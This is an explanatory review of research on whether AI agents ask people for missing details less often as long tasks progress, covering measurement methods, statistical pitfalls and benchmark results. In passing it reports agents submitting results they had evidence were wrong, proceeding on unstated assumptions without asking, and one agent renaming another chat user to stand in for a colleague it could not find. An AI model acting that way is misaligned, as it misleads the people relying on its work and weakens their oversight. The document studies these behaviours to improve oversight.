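# Why AI agents may ask for help less as a task goes on

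## Long agent runs and the option to ask a person

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and lets it work step by step, using tools that can search a folder, run code, open a web page or send a message. Agents now repair software, fill in spreadsheets and compile reports, and a single attempt can take dozens or hundreds of steps with nobody watching. Many can also stop to ask a person a question when the instructions leave something out. It is an open question whether they ask less as a run goes on, and why they might.

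### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces more text, and a program that runs the model in a loop. The program first gives the model instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model replies with a message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text, and passes the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on turns or cost.

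A step is one tool call or one message. The context is the text the model can read when it chooses its next step. It includes the model's earlier messages and tool calls, and it is the model's only record of what has happened in the run. An agent can save notes to a file, but it has to read the file back into the context to use them. A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, calls and results in one attempt, and depth is how far into the trajectory the agent is.

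Every turn lengthens the context, because both the call and its result stay there. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the context holds 30,000 tokens at step 30. But the model has read about 465,000 in total, because it rereads the whole context at each step. The total therefore grows much faster than the number of steps. Attempts at the 20 very long software tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) average 27.2 million tokens, which presumably includes this rereading.

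Software work fills the context especially quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a codebase of more than 100,000 lines does not fit in a model's context, so the agent has to search it and read it piece by piece. Each file it opens adds to the context. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) used a second model to classify failed runs on hard programming problems, and attributed about a third of Claude Sonnet 4's failures to context overflow.

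### Asking as one more tool call

An ask tool lets an agent put a question to a person. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave their agents an ask tool with two fields, one for the question and an optional one for background. According to its description, the model should use it when the task is ambiguous or when it needs specific details to proceed. The program treats a question like any other tool call, and the answer comes back as a result that stays in the context. Asking is therefore one of many options at every step, and an agent may never take it.

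Using real people in thousands of test runs is slow and expensive, so researchers usually have a second language model play the user. In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), this simulated user has the complete task, the shortened version given to the agent, and a list of what the researchers removed. They instruct it to supply exactly the missing detail when the agent asks for it, and to leave everything else to the agent's judgment. In one variant, if a question goes beyond the original task, the simulated user replies that it is not sure or cannot remember.

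This makes the measurements clean but the tests less realistic. The simulated user answers at once and never loses patience, whereas Pu and colleagues name interruption, delay and eroded trust as drawbacks of asking a human supervisor. Both teams also warn the agent in its instructions that the task may lack critical information, and point it to the ask tool. Agents in offices seldom get such a hint, so agents probably ask more in these tests than they would in ordinary use.

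### How a doubt becomes an assumption

Gulati and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent preparing a quarterly report. It spends 30 actions building the wrong table before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. One question at step two would have prevented the wasted work. A similar confusion arose in one of their test runs, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked, "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?"

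Suppose a company's fiscal year begins on 1 July, so its first fiscal quarter runs from July to September, while the first calendar quarter runs from January to March. A manager asks an agent for "the Q1 report". At step 1 the agent lists the files in a shared folder. At step 2 it opens the revenue ledger, finds dates but no quarter labels, and writes that "Q1" could mean either period and that it will use the calendar quarter for now.

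At step 5 the agent writes a script that keeps the rows from January to March. By step 12 it has saved a table under a file name that contains those months. It draws charts from the table around step 20, and at step 30 it is writing a paragraph on why revenue dipped in February. Nothing between step 2 and step 30 told the agent which quarter the manager meant. The context now holds one sentence expressing doubt and more than two dozen later steps, most of which are based on January to March. The words "for now" are still near the top of the context, but the draft report does not repeat them.

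Sometimes the agent does ask at step 30, or at step 13 when it notices that the company's budget file starts in July. The case is useful because the agent could ask the same question at any step and get the same answer, while almost everything else changes.

### Information gaps and their four kinds

An information gap is something the task requires that nobody has told the agent and that it cannot reliably work out. The gap stays open until someone tells the agent the answer or the agent discovers it. A task is underspecified if its instructions leave at least one such gap. Many omissions don't leave a gap. For example, if the shared folder contains only one ledger, the agent can find it without being told its name.

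Pu and colleagues sort missing information into four kinds, which they arrived at by looking at how agents failed on 33 office tasks.

| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example from the dataset's taxonomy | In the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", with no reader or length | A spreadsheet or a written memo |
| Constraint | A rule, threshold, method or time range | "List top customers", by revenue or by count | Which months to include |
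| Input | The file, database or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", with no location | Which of two ledgers is authoritative |
| Context | Background knowledge, jargon or house conventions | "Send the report to the team", without saying which | That this company says "Q1" for its fiscal quarter |

"Context" in the table's last row means only background knowledge, not all the text a model can read. The kinds also overlap. The dataset's finer subdivisions put time periods under constraint but terminology and conventions under context, so the fiscal-quarter gap could go under either, depending on how one describes it. Pu and colleagues also distinguish missing information from wording with several valid readings, and the gap is close to that boundary because "Q1" has two readings, though only one gives this manager a usable report.

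### Three sets of tasks

Most of the relevant experiments use tasks from the same three collections, which all began as tests of whether agents can do the work when the instructions are complete.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,000 requests that agents answer with 220 tools on 36 real servers. It is named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that agents use to find and call outside tools. In most of the requests, a later call depends on what an earlier one returned. The reference solutions average 9.8 tool calls.

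*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with its own file storage, chat system and coworkers. It includes 175 tasks, each divided into checkpoints so that an agent earns credit for partial work. The best model tested averaged about 27 steps per task, counting each call to the model as a step.

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 programming problems, 731 of them public, from 41 code repositories. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Deng and colleagues stopped each run at 50 turns and added written requirements to every problem to remove ambiguity. When they withheld these requirements and the names that the tests depended on, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, partly because only a narrow range of solutions can pass the tests.

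Gulati and colleagues counted actions the same way on tasks from all three collections, which makes their run lengths easier to compare. With full instructions, runs averaged 6 to 20 actions on MCP-Atlas, 6 to 49 on TheAgentCompany and 1 to 121 on SWE-Bench Pro. These runs are short compared with the attempts in *SWE-Marathon*, and findings from them may not apply to runs that last for hours.

### How LHAW removes information

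LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) is a procedure for turning complete tasks into underspecified ones, and the name of the resulting dataset. Pu and colleagues start with tasks that agents already do reasonably well, so a later failure is more likely to come from the missing detail than from lack of skill.

A language model first reads the complete instructions and marks each separate piece of information that one could take out. It gives the piece two scores, each of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes if the agent uses a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The pieces most worth removing are those with the highest value of

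priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

An output file name that the agent must get exactly right scores 1 on criticality and 0 on guessability, so its priority is 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5 on guessability, which halves its priority.

The model then rewrites the instructions, and can either delete the chosen piece or replace it with something vaguer. The released dataset uses deletion, of one or two pieces at a time. One of the office tasks asks the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and to put the results in a payroll spreadsheet. The shortened version names the same files and spreadsheet but leaves out the calculation. A column headed "Total Earnings" remains, however, and a capable agent might infer the missing calculation from it.

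Because of such doubts, agents attempt each shortened task several times in the last stage. Pu and colleagues record the number of successes *c* and the set *S* of distinct end states, where an end state is the pattern of checkpoints that a run passed and failed. They call a variant outcome-critical if *c* = 0. If *c* > 0, the variant is divergent when the runs ended in more than one state and benign when they all ended in the same state, meaning that the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. Runs that all fail in the same way need a further check, because the deletion may have produced a different but valid task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", and an agent that finds all users has missed nothing. A judging model identifies such cases, and the researchers discard them.

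This process yielded 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The final dataset draws on all three collections and has 285 variants, 121 of them outcome-critical.

The check works well on MCP-Atlas. With complete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 50 of the tasks behind the outcome-critical variants in at least one of three attempts. It solved 14% of the shortened versions without an ask tool and 70% with one. The outcome-critical label is less reliable on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 variants with that label without the missing details, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them. One model may easily infer a detail that another cannot, so a model that does not ask about it may not need to.

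### Why depth matters for oversight

People have few ways to oversee a run once it has started. They can watch it live, which defeats much of the purpose of using an agent, set rules in advance that require approval for certain actions, or inspect the finished product. By contrast, when the agent asks a question, a person can make a particular decision while it is still open. In the quarterly report example, if the agent doesn't ask, the manager receives a tidy document headed "Q1" and may have no reason to check the dates.

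Some gaps only appear late, for example when an agent finds at step 25 that two ledgers disagree. If agents were less inclined to ask by then, people would have the least say over choices that much finished work already depends on. Agents also find substitutes for asking. Xu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question on the company chat, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

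An agent may become less likely to ask about information it still lacks the further it gets into a run, but no published study appears to have measured this step by step while holding the need for help constant. Three explanations are somewhat plausible. The first is dilution, in which an early expression of uncertainty has less influence on the next step as more text accumulates in the context. The second is plan commitment, in which the agent sticks to an earlier plan or assumption more than the evidence now supports. The third is self-conditioning, in which the model imitates its own record, so a long series of steps without a question makes another such step more likely.

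## What counts as a decline in asking

A researcher can use logs of agent runs to measure in at least four ways whether agents ask less as a run goes on, and these measures may show different trends. Some can fall even though no agent has become less inclined to ask, and others can hold steady or rise while every agent is asking less about what it doesn't know.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the ask rate:

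ask rate = trajectories with at least one question ÷ all trajectories.

This formula does not include depth, so the researcher can only compare the ask rate on long tasks with the rate on short ones. But long tasks give the agent more opportunities to ask. If an agent asks with the same probability h at every step, its chance of asking at least once in L steps is 1 − (1 − h)^L. If h is 2%, that chance is 18% for a 10-step task and 64% for a 50-step task. The ask rate can be higher on long tasks even when the agent becomes less inclined to ask as it goes on. For example, if an agent asks with a probability of 4% at each of the first ten steps and 2% at each later step, its ask rate is 34% on 10-step tasks and 70% on 50-step tasks.

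Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is evidence about which tasks prompt questions, but it doesn't show whether Claude asks less at step 40 of a task than at step 4. Complex tasks probably have more gaps to ask about as well as more steps. Anthropic also cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

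The position of the first question does refer to depth. If T is the step of the first question and L the length of the run, then

first-question position = average of T ÷ L, over the trajectories that contain a question.

The average position of an agent's first question can be early even if its chance of asking never changes, so an early average alone does not show that agents stop asking later. In runs of 50 steps, an agent that asks with a constant probability of 10% per step will ask its first question around step 10 on average, a fifth of the way through. With a probability of 1%, the average is step 23, or 47% of the way through. An average near the middle of the run is therefore roughly what to expect from an agent that seldom asks and is equally likely to ask at every step. The average also excludes runs in which the agent never asked.

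The ask hazard comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a relapse. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, describe a hazard as the rate of events among those still at risk. Here an agent is at risk while it is still working and has not yet asked:

ask hazard at step t = first questions at step t ÷ trajectories that reach step t without a question.

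This measure tracks asking step by step, but it doesn't account for whether the agent has anything to ask about. It also ignores everything after the first question. That loses nothing for a model that asks only once, but in the sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran with GPT-5.2, it would discard 37 of the model's 89 questions.

The needed-ask probability adds the missing condition:

needed-ask probability at step t = open gaps that the agent asks about at step t ÷ relevant gaps open at step t.

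A gap is relevant if the remaining work depends on the missing information and the agent has already read enough to notice the gap. Without the second requirement, the measure would count an agent as failing to ask about a conflict between two files it had not yet opened. The claim is that an agent becomes less likely to ask about information it still lacks, and this is the only one of the four measures that counts only cases where the information is still missing. The other three also change with the length of the run or the amount of missing information.

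*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, called blocker recall. Human experts built three to five "blockers" into each of its programming and database tasks, in the form of missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. Blocker recall is the share of these that the agent asks a relevant question about. It takes into account whether the agent needs help, but it is calculated over the whole run, not at each step.

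Splitting recall into early and late blockers wouldn't quite solve this. Suppose the agent has a 5% probability of asking about any open gap at each step of a 50-step run. If a gap becomes visible at step 5, the agent has 46 chances to ask and will ask about 91% of such gaps. If a gap becomes visible at step 40, it has 11 chances and will ask about only 43%. The researcher has to divide the number of asks by the number of steps at which each gap was open, as the needed-ask probability does.

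### A falling hazard among unchanging agents

Suppose that in half of 1,000 long trajectories the agent has a constant ask hazard of 10% per step, and in the other half a constant 1%. A researcher who cannot tell the two groups apart computes a single hazard at each step for all the trajectories in which the agent has not yet asked for help.

| Step | Not yet asked, 10% group | Not yet asked, 1% group | Pooled ask hazard |
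|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 11 | 174 | 452 | 3.5% |
| 21 | 61 | 409 | 2.2% |
| 51 | 3 | 303 | 1.1% |

The pooled figure falls by four-fifths because the trajectories inclined to ask do so early and drop out of the count. If p(t) is the share of the remaining trajectories that belong to the 10% group, the pooled hazard is

p(t) × 10% + (1 − p(t)) × 1%,

and p(t) shrinks from a half at step 1 to under 1% at step 51.

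Statisticians call such hidden differences unobserved heterogeneity, or frailty. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, derive the same formula and apply it to people released from prison. The rate of reoffending falls with time since release, which could happen even if there were two groups, the "reformed" and the "incorrigible", each with a constant risk. Selection can even hide an increase in risk. In another of their examples, most of a population faces a steadily rising hazard while a small group is immune. The pooled hazard first rises and then falls, because eventually most of the people left are immune.

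In the sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran, one of the three models never asked a question, so pooling the three would push the hazard of asking down with depth, whatever the other two did. Separating the models would help but wouldn't be enough, because data-analysis tasks also drew more questions than simple administrative ones.

Selection matters more when the groups differ more and ask more often. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the effect with a common event and a fivefold difference in risk, and point out that it is smaller when events are rare or the hidden differences are modest. With hazards of 2% and 1% in place of 10% and 1%, the pooled hazard would fall only from 1.5% at step 1 to about 1.4% at step 51. If agents with such similar hazards showed a fourfold fall, selection between them could not be the main reason.

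The shape of the curve alone doesn't show whether agents become less likely to ask for help as a task goes on. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* describes a similar ambiguity in comparisons between groups of patients or other individuals, where a difference in hazard may appear to shrink over time because of selection or because it really is shrinking.

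Selection also affects the needed-ask probability. Suppose each of the 1,000 trajectories starts with one visible gap that stays open until the agent asks about it. The gap is then open in exactly the trajectories where the agent has not yet asked, so the needed-ask probability equals the ask hazard at every step and falls with it. Conditioning on need removes the effect of changes in need, but not the effect of differences between trajectories. To remove that too, an experimenter would open the same gap at a random depth and watch the next few steps, before the agents more likely to ask have closed it.

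### Gaps that close

An agent may also ask less over time because its earlier questions leave fewer gaps to ask about. Suppose a task has four visible gaps, and at each step the agent has an independent 5% chance of asking about each gap that is still open. While all four are open, the chance of at least one question at a given step is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. When one remains, it is 5%. The number of questions per step would fall even though the agent is still just as likely to ask about any given open gap.

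This affects the ask hazard less because that measure stops at the first question. But an agent can also fill a gap without asking. If it finds a glossary at step 8, it may learn what the manager means by "Q1" and then have no reason to ask.

A subtler effect comes from changes in the mix of remaining gaps. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of oil exploration, where finding a given amount of oil has taken more and more drilling. Geologists may well have been getting better, but they tend to find the biggest and most accessible fields first. Agents probably ask about the most obvious gaps first too, so those left at step 40 may be the ones that are hard to notice at any step. The needed-ask probability averaged over all gaps would then fall because fewer easy gaps remain. Comparing the same gap at different depths avoids this problem.

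Training may also produce a decline that doesn't need fixing. When Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions, they gave it 0.3 points for a question about one of the blockers and took away 0.1 for a question that was irrelevant or already resolved. A model that learned from these rewards would ask less after each useful answer. Test rules can also cause a decline by capping the number of questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents that operate a web browser ask the user at most five questions in a run of up to 100 turns. After the fifth question, the agent can't ask another, however much it still needs to know.

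### A percentage of what length?

Measuring the first question's position as a percentage of the run has another problem, because asking the question can change how long the run is. Suppose an agent asks at step 10 which quarter the manager meant. If the answer confirms its guess and it finishes at step 20, the question came 50% of the way through. If the agent has to rebuild its table because of the answer and finishes at step 40, the question came at 25%. The agent seems to ask much earlier in the second run, even though it asked at the same step and in the same situation.

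The same difficulty affects comparisons between when agents ask and the best time to ask. Gulati and colleagues express the timing of an agent's first question as a percentage of that session's length. In a separate experiment, they supplied the missing detail themselves at points such as 10% or 50% of the average length of the agent's runs with complete instructions. They show both percentages on one axis.

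If an agent needs 20 steps with complete instructions and 40 without them, step 16 is 40% of the way through the longer run but 80% of the way through the shorter one. Comparing percentages between the two kinds of run therefore makes questions look earlier than they were if runs with missing information tend to be longer, and later if they tend to be shorter. Plotting raw step numbers next to the percentages would show which happened.

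### Gaps that appear on the way

The distortions described so far mostly create or exaggerate an apparent decline. Exploration has the opposite effect, because an agent that reads more files finds more contradictions and undefined terms to ask about. In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, most blockers become noticeable only after the agent starts exploring.

Suppose an agent has one visible gap in its information early in a run and a 6% chance per step of asking about it. Later it has three visible gaps, but its chance of asking about each has dropped to 2%. Its chance of asking at least one question per step has barely changed, from 6% to 5.9%. A researcher who looked only at the overall frequency of questions would miss that the agent had become two-thirds less likely to ask about any given gap.

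This means that the trend in the ask hazard, whether flat or falling, doesn't by itself show whether there is a problem. To interpret it, a researcher needs a list of gaps and the steps at which each one became visible and closed. Benchmarks that remove known details already come with this list, but someone would still have to go through the trajectories and mark the steps.

### Cases that test the definitions

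An agent that asks everything at the start has an ask rate of 100% and a first-question position close to zero. Its ask hazard is 100% at step 1 and undefined afterwards, because every trajectory already includes a question. If the answers close every gap, the needed-ask probability is also undefined after step 1, so there is no decline to report. Trinh and colleagues regard asking everything in advance as a degenerate strategy and designed their tasks so that it would fail. On such tasks the agent would meet new gaps at step 20 and not ask about them, and the needed-ask probability would correctly fall. The fall wouldn't show whether the cause was depth itself or a habit of asking only at the beginning of a job.

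In the quarterly report example, the agent wrote at step 2 that "Q1" could mean either period and carried on. That counts as not asking, since nobody who could have answered saw the sentence. Recording such cases separately from those where the agent never mentions the ambiguity is still useful, because an agent that no longer notices gaps has a different problem from one that notices them but doesn't ask.

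The second problem does occur. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures on database tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or made something up despite having a tool for asking. In eight of the 20, the model had explicit evidence that its result was wrong and submitted it anyway. The sample is small, and a language model classified the failures.

Requests for permission are harder to classify. A raw count of questions includes "May I overwrite the old file?", but the answer doesn't tell the agent which months to use. In the sample of Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, 11% of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Li and colleagues found that only 24% of their agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Requests for permission probably come late in many tasks,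 just before the agent sends or deletes something, so including them could hide a fall in questions about missing information.

The grammatical form of a question is a poor guide to whether it counts as asking for a missing detail. "Shall I send the report with the January to March figures?" asks for permission, but it also reveals the agent's assumption about which quarter is meant, and a manager who meant the fiscal quarter would say so. Trinh and colleagues sensibly count a partial match if a helpful person, hearing exactly those words, would naturally supply the missing detail.

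Finally, an agent may deliver the finished report and ask, "I used the calendar quarter; did you mean the fiscal one?" Counting only calls to the ask tool would miss this question. In many tests the run ends with the final message and nobody replies, whereas in a product such as Claude Code the user can answer and the work continues. The question should count towards the needed-ask probability because it addresses a gap that is still open, but it comes after all the work it could have saved. If an agent stayed silent from step 3 to step 39 and always asked at step 40, its asking would rise sharply at the end, and an average over the second half of the run would hide the earlier silence, so it is safer to report the last step separately.

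## What has been observed about when agents ask

Researchers have recorded agents' questions in hundreds of thousands of sessions, but mostly to find out whether agents ask, not when. None of the five studies discussed here reports the ask hazard at each step, let alone the needed-ask probability. Three tested agents on tasks with known gaps, and two recorded how people use coding agents in ordinary work. The best evidence on timing is a set of 75 first questions, most of which came in the second quarter of a run. They suggest that asking rises and then falls, rather than declining steadily from the first step.

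### First questions near the middle of a run

Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions, 100 with each of three models, in which the agents decided whether and when to ask for help. The sessions used seven base tasks from TheAgentCompany, with details missing about the goal in roughly half the cases and about an input in the other half. The agents had a tool for asking questions, and a simulated user supplied the missing detail on request. The researchers reported how often the agents asked and when they asked their first question.

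| Model | Sessions with a question | Total questions | Mean position of first question | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52 of 100 | 89 | 43% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 of 100 | 23 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 | – | – |

GPT-5.2 asked up to five questions in a session, while Claude never asked a second one.

The average positions of the first question are roughly what a constant chance of asking would produce. In sessions of 30 steps, a 2.4% chance per step would match GPT-5.2's ask rate and put its first question 46% of the way through on average. A 0.9% chance per step would match Claude's ask rate and put its first question 49% of the way through on average.

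The timing of the questions is harder to reconcile with a constant chance of asking. Of the two models' 75 first questions, 54 (72%) came between 25% and 50% of the way through the run. If the chance had been constant, only about 20 would have come in that period.

These counts put rough limits on the ask hazard, the rate at which agents ask in sessions that have no question yet. In 200 sessions between them, GPT-5.2 and Claude asked in at most 21, or about 11%, during the first quarter. In the second quarter, they asked in at least 27% of the sessions that had no question yet. In the whole second half, they asked in at most 14% of the sessions that still had none. Since the second half is twice as long as the second quarter, the hazard must have fallen by at least two-thirds after the midpoint, if depth is measured as a percentage of the session.

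That fall is also relevant to the needed-ask probability. Every session began with a known detail missing, so in a session without a question, that detail was usually still missing. In some tasks, however, the agent could infer it.

One reason not to make too much of this is that the medians suggest some of the sessions were very short. If the median is 50% for both models, at least 38 of the 75 first questions came at or after the midpoint. At most 21 came after it, so at least 17 came exactly at the midpoint, allowing for rounding. That would be an odd coincidence in runs of 40 steps, but not in short runs, where a question at step 2 of 4 or step 3 of 6 falls at exactly 50%. With complete instructions, agents needed as few as six actions on some tasks from this collection, so a "mid-run" question may have been only the agent's third action.

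The 300 sessions also cover only seven tasks, which each model repeated about 14 times. The cluster may simply mark the point when the agents opened the file that made the gap obvious. Selection could also explain the later fall, if some of the seven tasks prompted questions much more readily than others.

Asking more questions was not associated with more success. Claude completed 11% of its sessions successfully, and GPT-5.2 completed 3%. Gulati and colleagues hypothesize that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number. Their description of the questions makes this doubtful, because they call GPT-5.2's questions specific and actionable and Claude's broader, as in "Could you clarify what format you'd like the output in?"

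### Ask rates on short and long tasks

Pu and colleagues measured ask rates on all three collections in their dataset, running each model three times on each shortened task. The columns below are ordered roughly by the length of the runs in each collection, from shortest to longest.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
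| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

All four models with results on SWE-Bench Pro asked least there, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more on TheAgentCompany than on MCP-Atlas. If the chance of asking were the same at every step, the ask rate would instead rise with run length. The results could mean that agents ask less as runs get longer.

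But the collections differ in many ways besides length, including how much an agent needs to ask. Without an ask tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the shortened programming tasks in at least one of three attempts, and having the tool did not raise that figure. On MCP-Atlas, the tool raised the model's success rate from 39% to 71%. Agents also reliably fill the gap themselves in more of the programming tasks (35 of 100) than in those from MCP-Atlas (20 of 100) or TheAgentCompany (15 of 85).

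Lower need can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its programming runs and improved from 69% to 91% with the tool. Agents may also be more likely to guess when programming. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know general engineering practice so well that they fall back on common patterns, even where these are wrong for the task. An agent repairing code can copy the style of the surrounding files, but one asked to "send the report to the team" has no such default. The setup may also matter, since the agents ran in a different program, with different tools, on each collection.

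Any of these differences could produce the pattern in the table, even if each agent behaved the same way at step 5 and step 50. To test the effect of length alone, a researcher would have to put the same gap into a short and a long version of the same job.

The table also conflicts with the 300 unscripted sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs on TheAgentCompany according to Pu and colleagues, but in 23% according to Gulati and colleagues, who took their tasks from the same dataset. Gulati and colleagues also found lower rates for GPT-5.2 (52%, compared with 87%) and Gemini 3 Flash (0%, compared with 32%). With 255 runs per model in one study and 100 in the other, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The three models rank in the same order in both studies, so which models ask most may be stable even though how often they ask is not.

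A likely reason is the set-up around the model, since the two studies used different selections of tasks and probably different instructions. Small changes in instructions can have a large effect, as Pu and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. The model asked 186 questions with their usual prompt. It asked 266 when they added a note that the user was in a live session waiting to answer, and 124 when the note instead described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. An effect of this size could easily hide any effect of depth, so a comparison of short and long runs would have to keep the prompt identical.

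In a separate check, the same study had a language model look for seven kinds of fault in 920 runs in which agents had asked something. It found faults of timing or strategy in 0% to 4% of runs, depending on the agent's model, and poor question quality in 45% to 97%, most often because the agent had packed several questions into one. By these counts, agents rarely ask at inappropriate points, although Gulati and colleagues cite the analysis as independent evidence that they do.

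However, the check leaves out the most important case, an agent that never asks. The judging model saw only runs with at least one question, so it couldn't count staying silent throughout as bad timing. Even so, it judged that the agent had asked about too little in 21% to 31% of the runs it saw, depending on the model. These agents knew how to use the tool, since they had already used it. The counts don't show whether they stopped asking because they failed to notice a gap, or at what step they should have asked again.

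### Questions that depend on exploration

Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, which is built around exploration, has 300 tasks. Half are programming problems from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are database questions from BIRD, which the agent answers by writing a query. The tasks contain 1,131 blockers, an average of 3.8 per task. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but the task doesn't define how short a quick stop is.

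The need to ask is better established in this test than in the others. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models without an ask tool passed it at most 5% of the time and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given every missing detail in advance. They also rejected blockers whose answers an agent could guess or find by searching. When an agent asks a question, a language model compares the question with the list of blockers and returns either the matching detail or the words "irrelevant question".

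Besides blocker recall, the results include precision, the share of an agent's questions that concerned a blocker.

| Model | Database recall | Database precision | Programming recall | Programming precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

Every model asked about fewer than 40% of the blockers in the programming tasks. An agent can't pass a task while a blocker is unresolved, so success rates fell too. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, and 39% when it had to ask for it. Agents often don't ask when they need help, but from these results, they could be staying silent at every step or only at late ones.

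One experiment is more relevant to timing. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 each database task's description and the ask tool, but removed the tools for inspecting the database, running queries and looking up business rules. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%, or from about 2.3 blockers to 0.4 in an average task with 3.8 blockers. The fall was smallest for contradictory instructions, which an agent can often spot just by reading the task. It was larger for missing and ambiguous details, because the agent usually has to see the tables before it can tell that, say, any of seven columns might be the "overall" rating.

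Most of Claude's useful questions therefore depended on something it learned after it started. If other agents work the same way, the ask hazard should rise early in a run, as it seems to have in the 300 unscripted sessions. A low rate of asking at step 1 would then not be a sign of overconfidence, and a researcher using step 1 as the baseline could miss a later fall in willingness to ask.

However, the experiment doesn't exactly reproduce the first step of a normal run. An agent that has tools but hasn't used them yet may hold back a question because it expects to find the answer, whereas an agent without tools can't look for it. The result also comes from one model and one kind of task. It is good evidence that exploration leads agents to ask questions, but it doesn't show whether an agent will still ask about information that it noticed was missing 20 steps earlier and still lacks.

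The test's replies could affect whether an agent keeps asking. If an agent asks a reasonable question that isn't on the list, it receives "irrelevant question" and may conclude that further questions are pointless. A person would more likely say that the choice didn't matter, or ask what the agent meant. Precision was around 50%, so agents received this reply to about half their questions, and part of any decline in asking on this test might be a response to unhelpful answers.

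### Silence with and without awareness

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. Some model families mostly failed to notice that anything was wrong, while others noticed but carried on.

Most of the GPT models' failures came from acting on wrong beliefs. On database tasks, 73% to 93% of their tool-use failures involved the right tool with the wrong inputs, and 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures started from a false belief. Giving them an ask tool barely changed this pattern. A model that is sure "quick" means under 25 seconds has no reason to ask what it means at any point in the task.

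Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that something was wrong, and it was the only model that said outright that a task was infeasible. In 45% of its failures in one of three categories, which the researchers call alignment, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. The analysis covers runs with and without an ask tool, so in some of these cases Claude may have had nobody to ask. But it did have the tool in the smaller sample of 20 failures discussed earlier, and eight of those followed much the same pattern.

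These cases are the clearest examples of an agent not asking for help, late in a run, with a problem it knew it had, but they do not show that lateness was the cause. An agent can only submit at the end, so this kind of failure will always appear at the last step, even if the model would have been just as reluctant to ask at step 5. To test whether lateness matters, a researcher would have to find the earlier points in the same runs where Claude admitted to being stuck and count how often it asked for help there.

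### Complexity is not depth

People who use coding agents at work write their own instructions and may answer questions badly, slowly or not at all. Anthropic studied 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and had Claude itself estimate how complex each user's goal was. Claude stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals, and its stops increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. These findings compare different kinds of task, not different stages of a run.

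A complex goal can prompt a question before any work begins. An agent that asked at step 1 in 3% of simple sessions and 7% of complex ones, and never at later steps, would ask more than twice as often on complex goals, yet its ask hazard would be zero from step 2 onwards. Anthropic names Plan Mode as a possible influence on the figures. In this mode, Claude presents a plan before making changes, so questions tend to come at the start of a job. The sessions with the most planning probably have the most complex goals.

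The opposite pattern, in which an agent asks more as a task goes on, would fit equally well. Claude might ask nothing at the start of a complex job, then stop to ask for help at step 60, when it finds that two parts of the program are incompatible.

In a sample of completed turns, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 12% to request missing credentials or access. An agent is likely to offer a choice between approaches before it builds anything, and to request test results afterwards. If complex goals involve more of both, Claude would stop more often on them even if it were no more likely to ask about a missing requirement.

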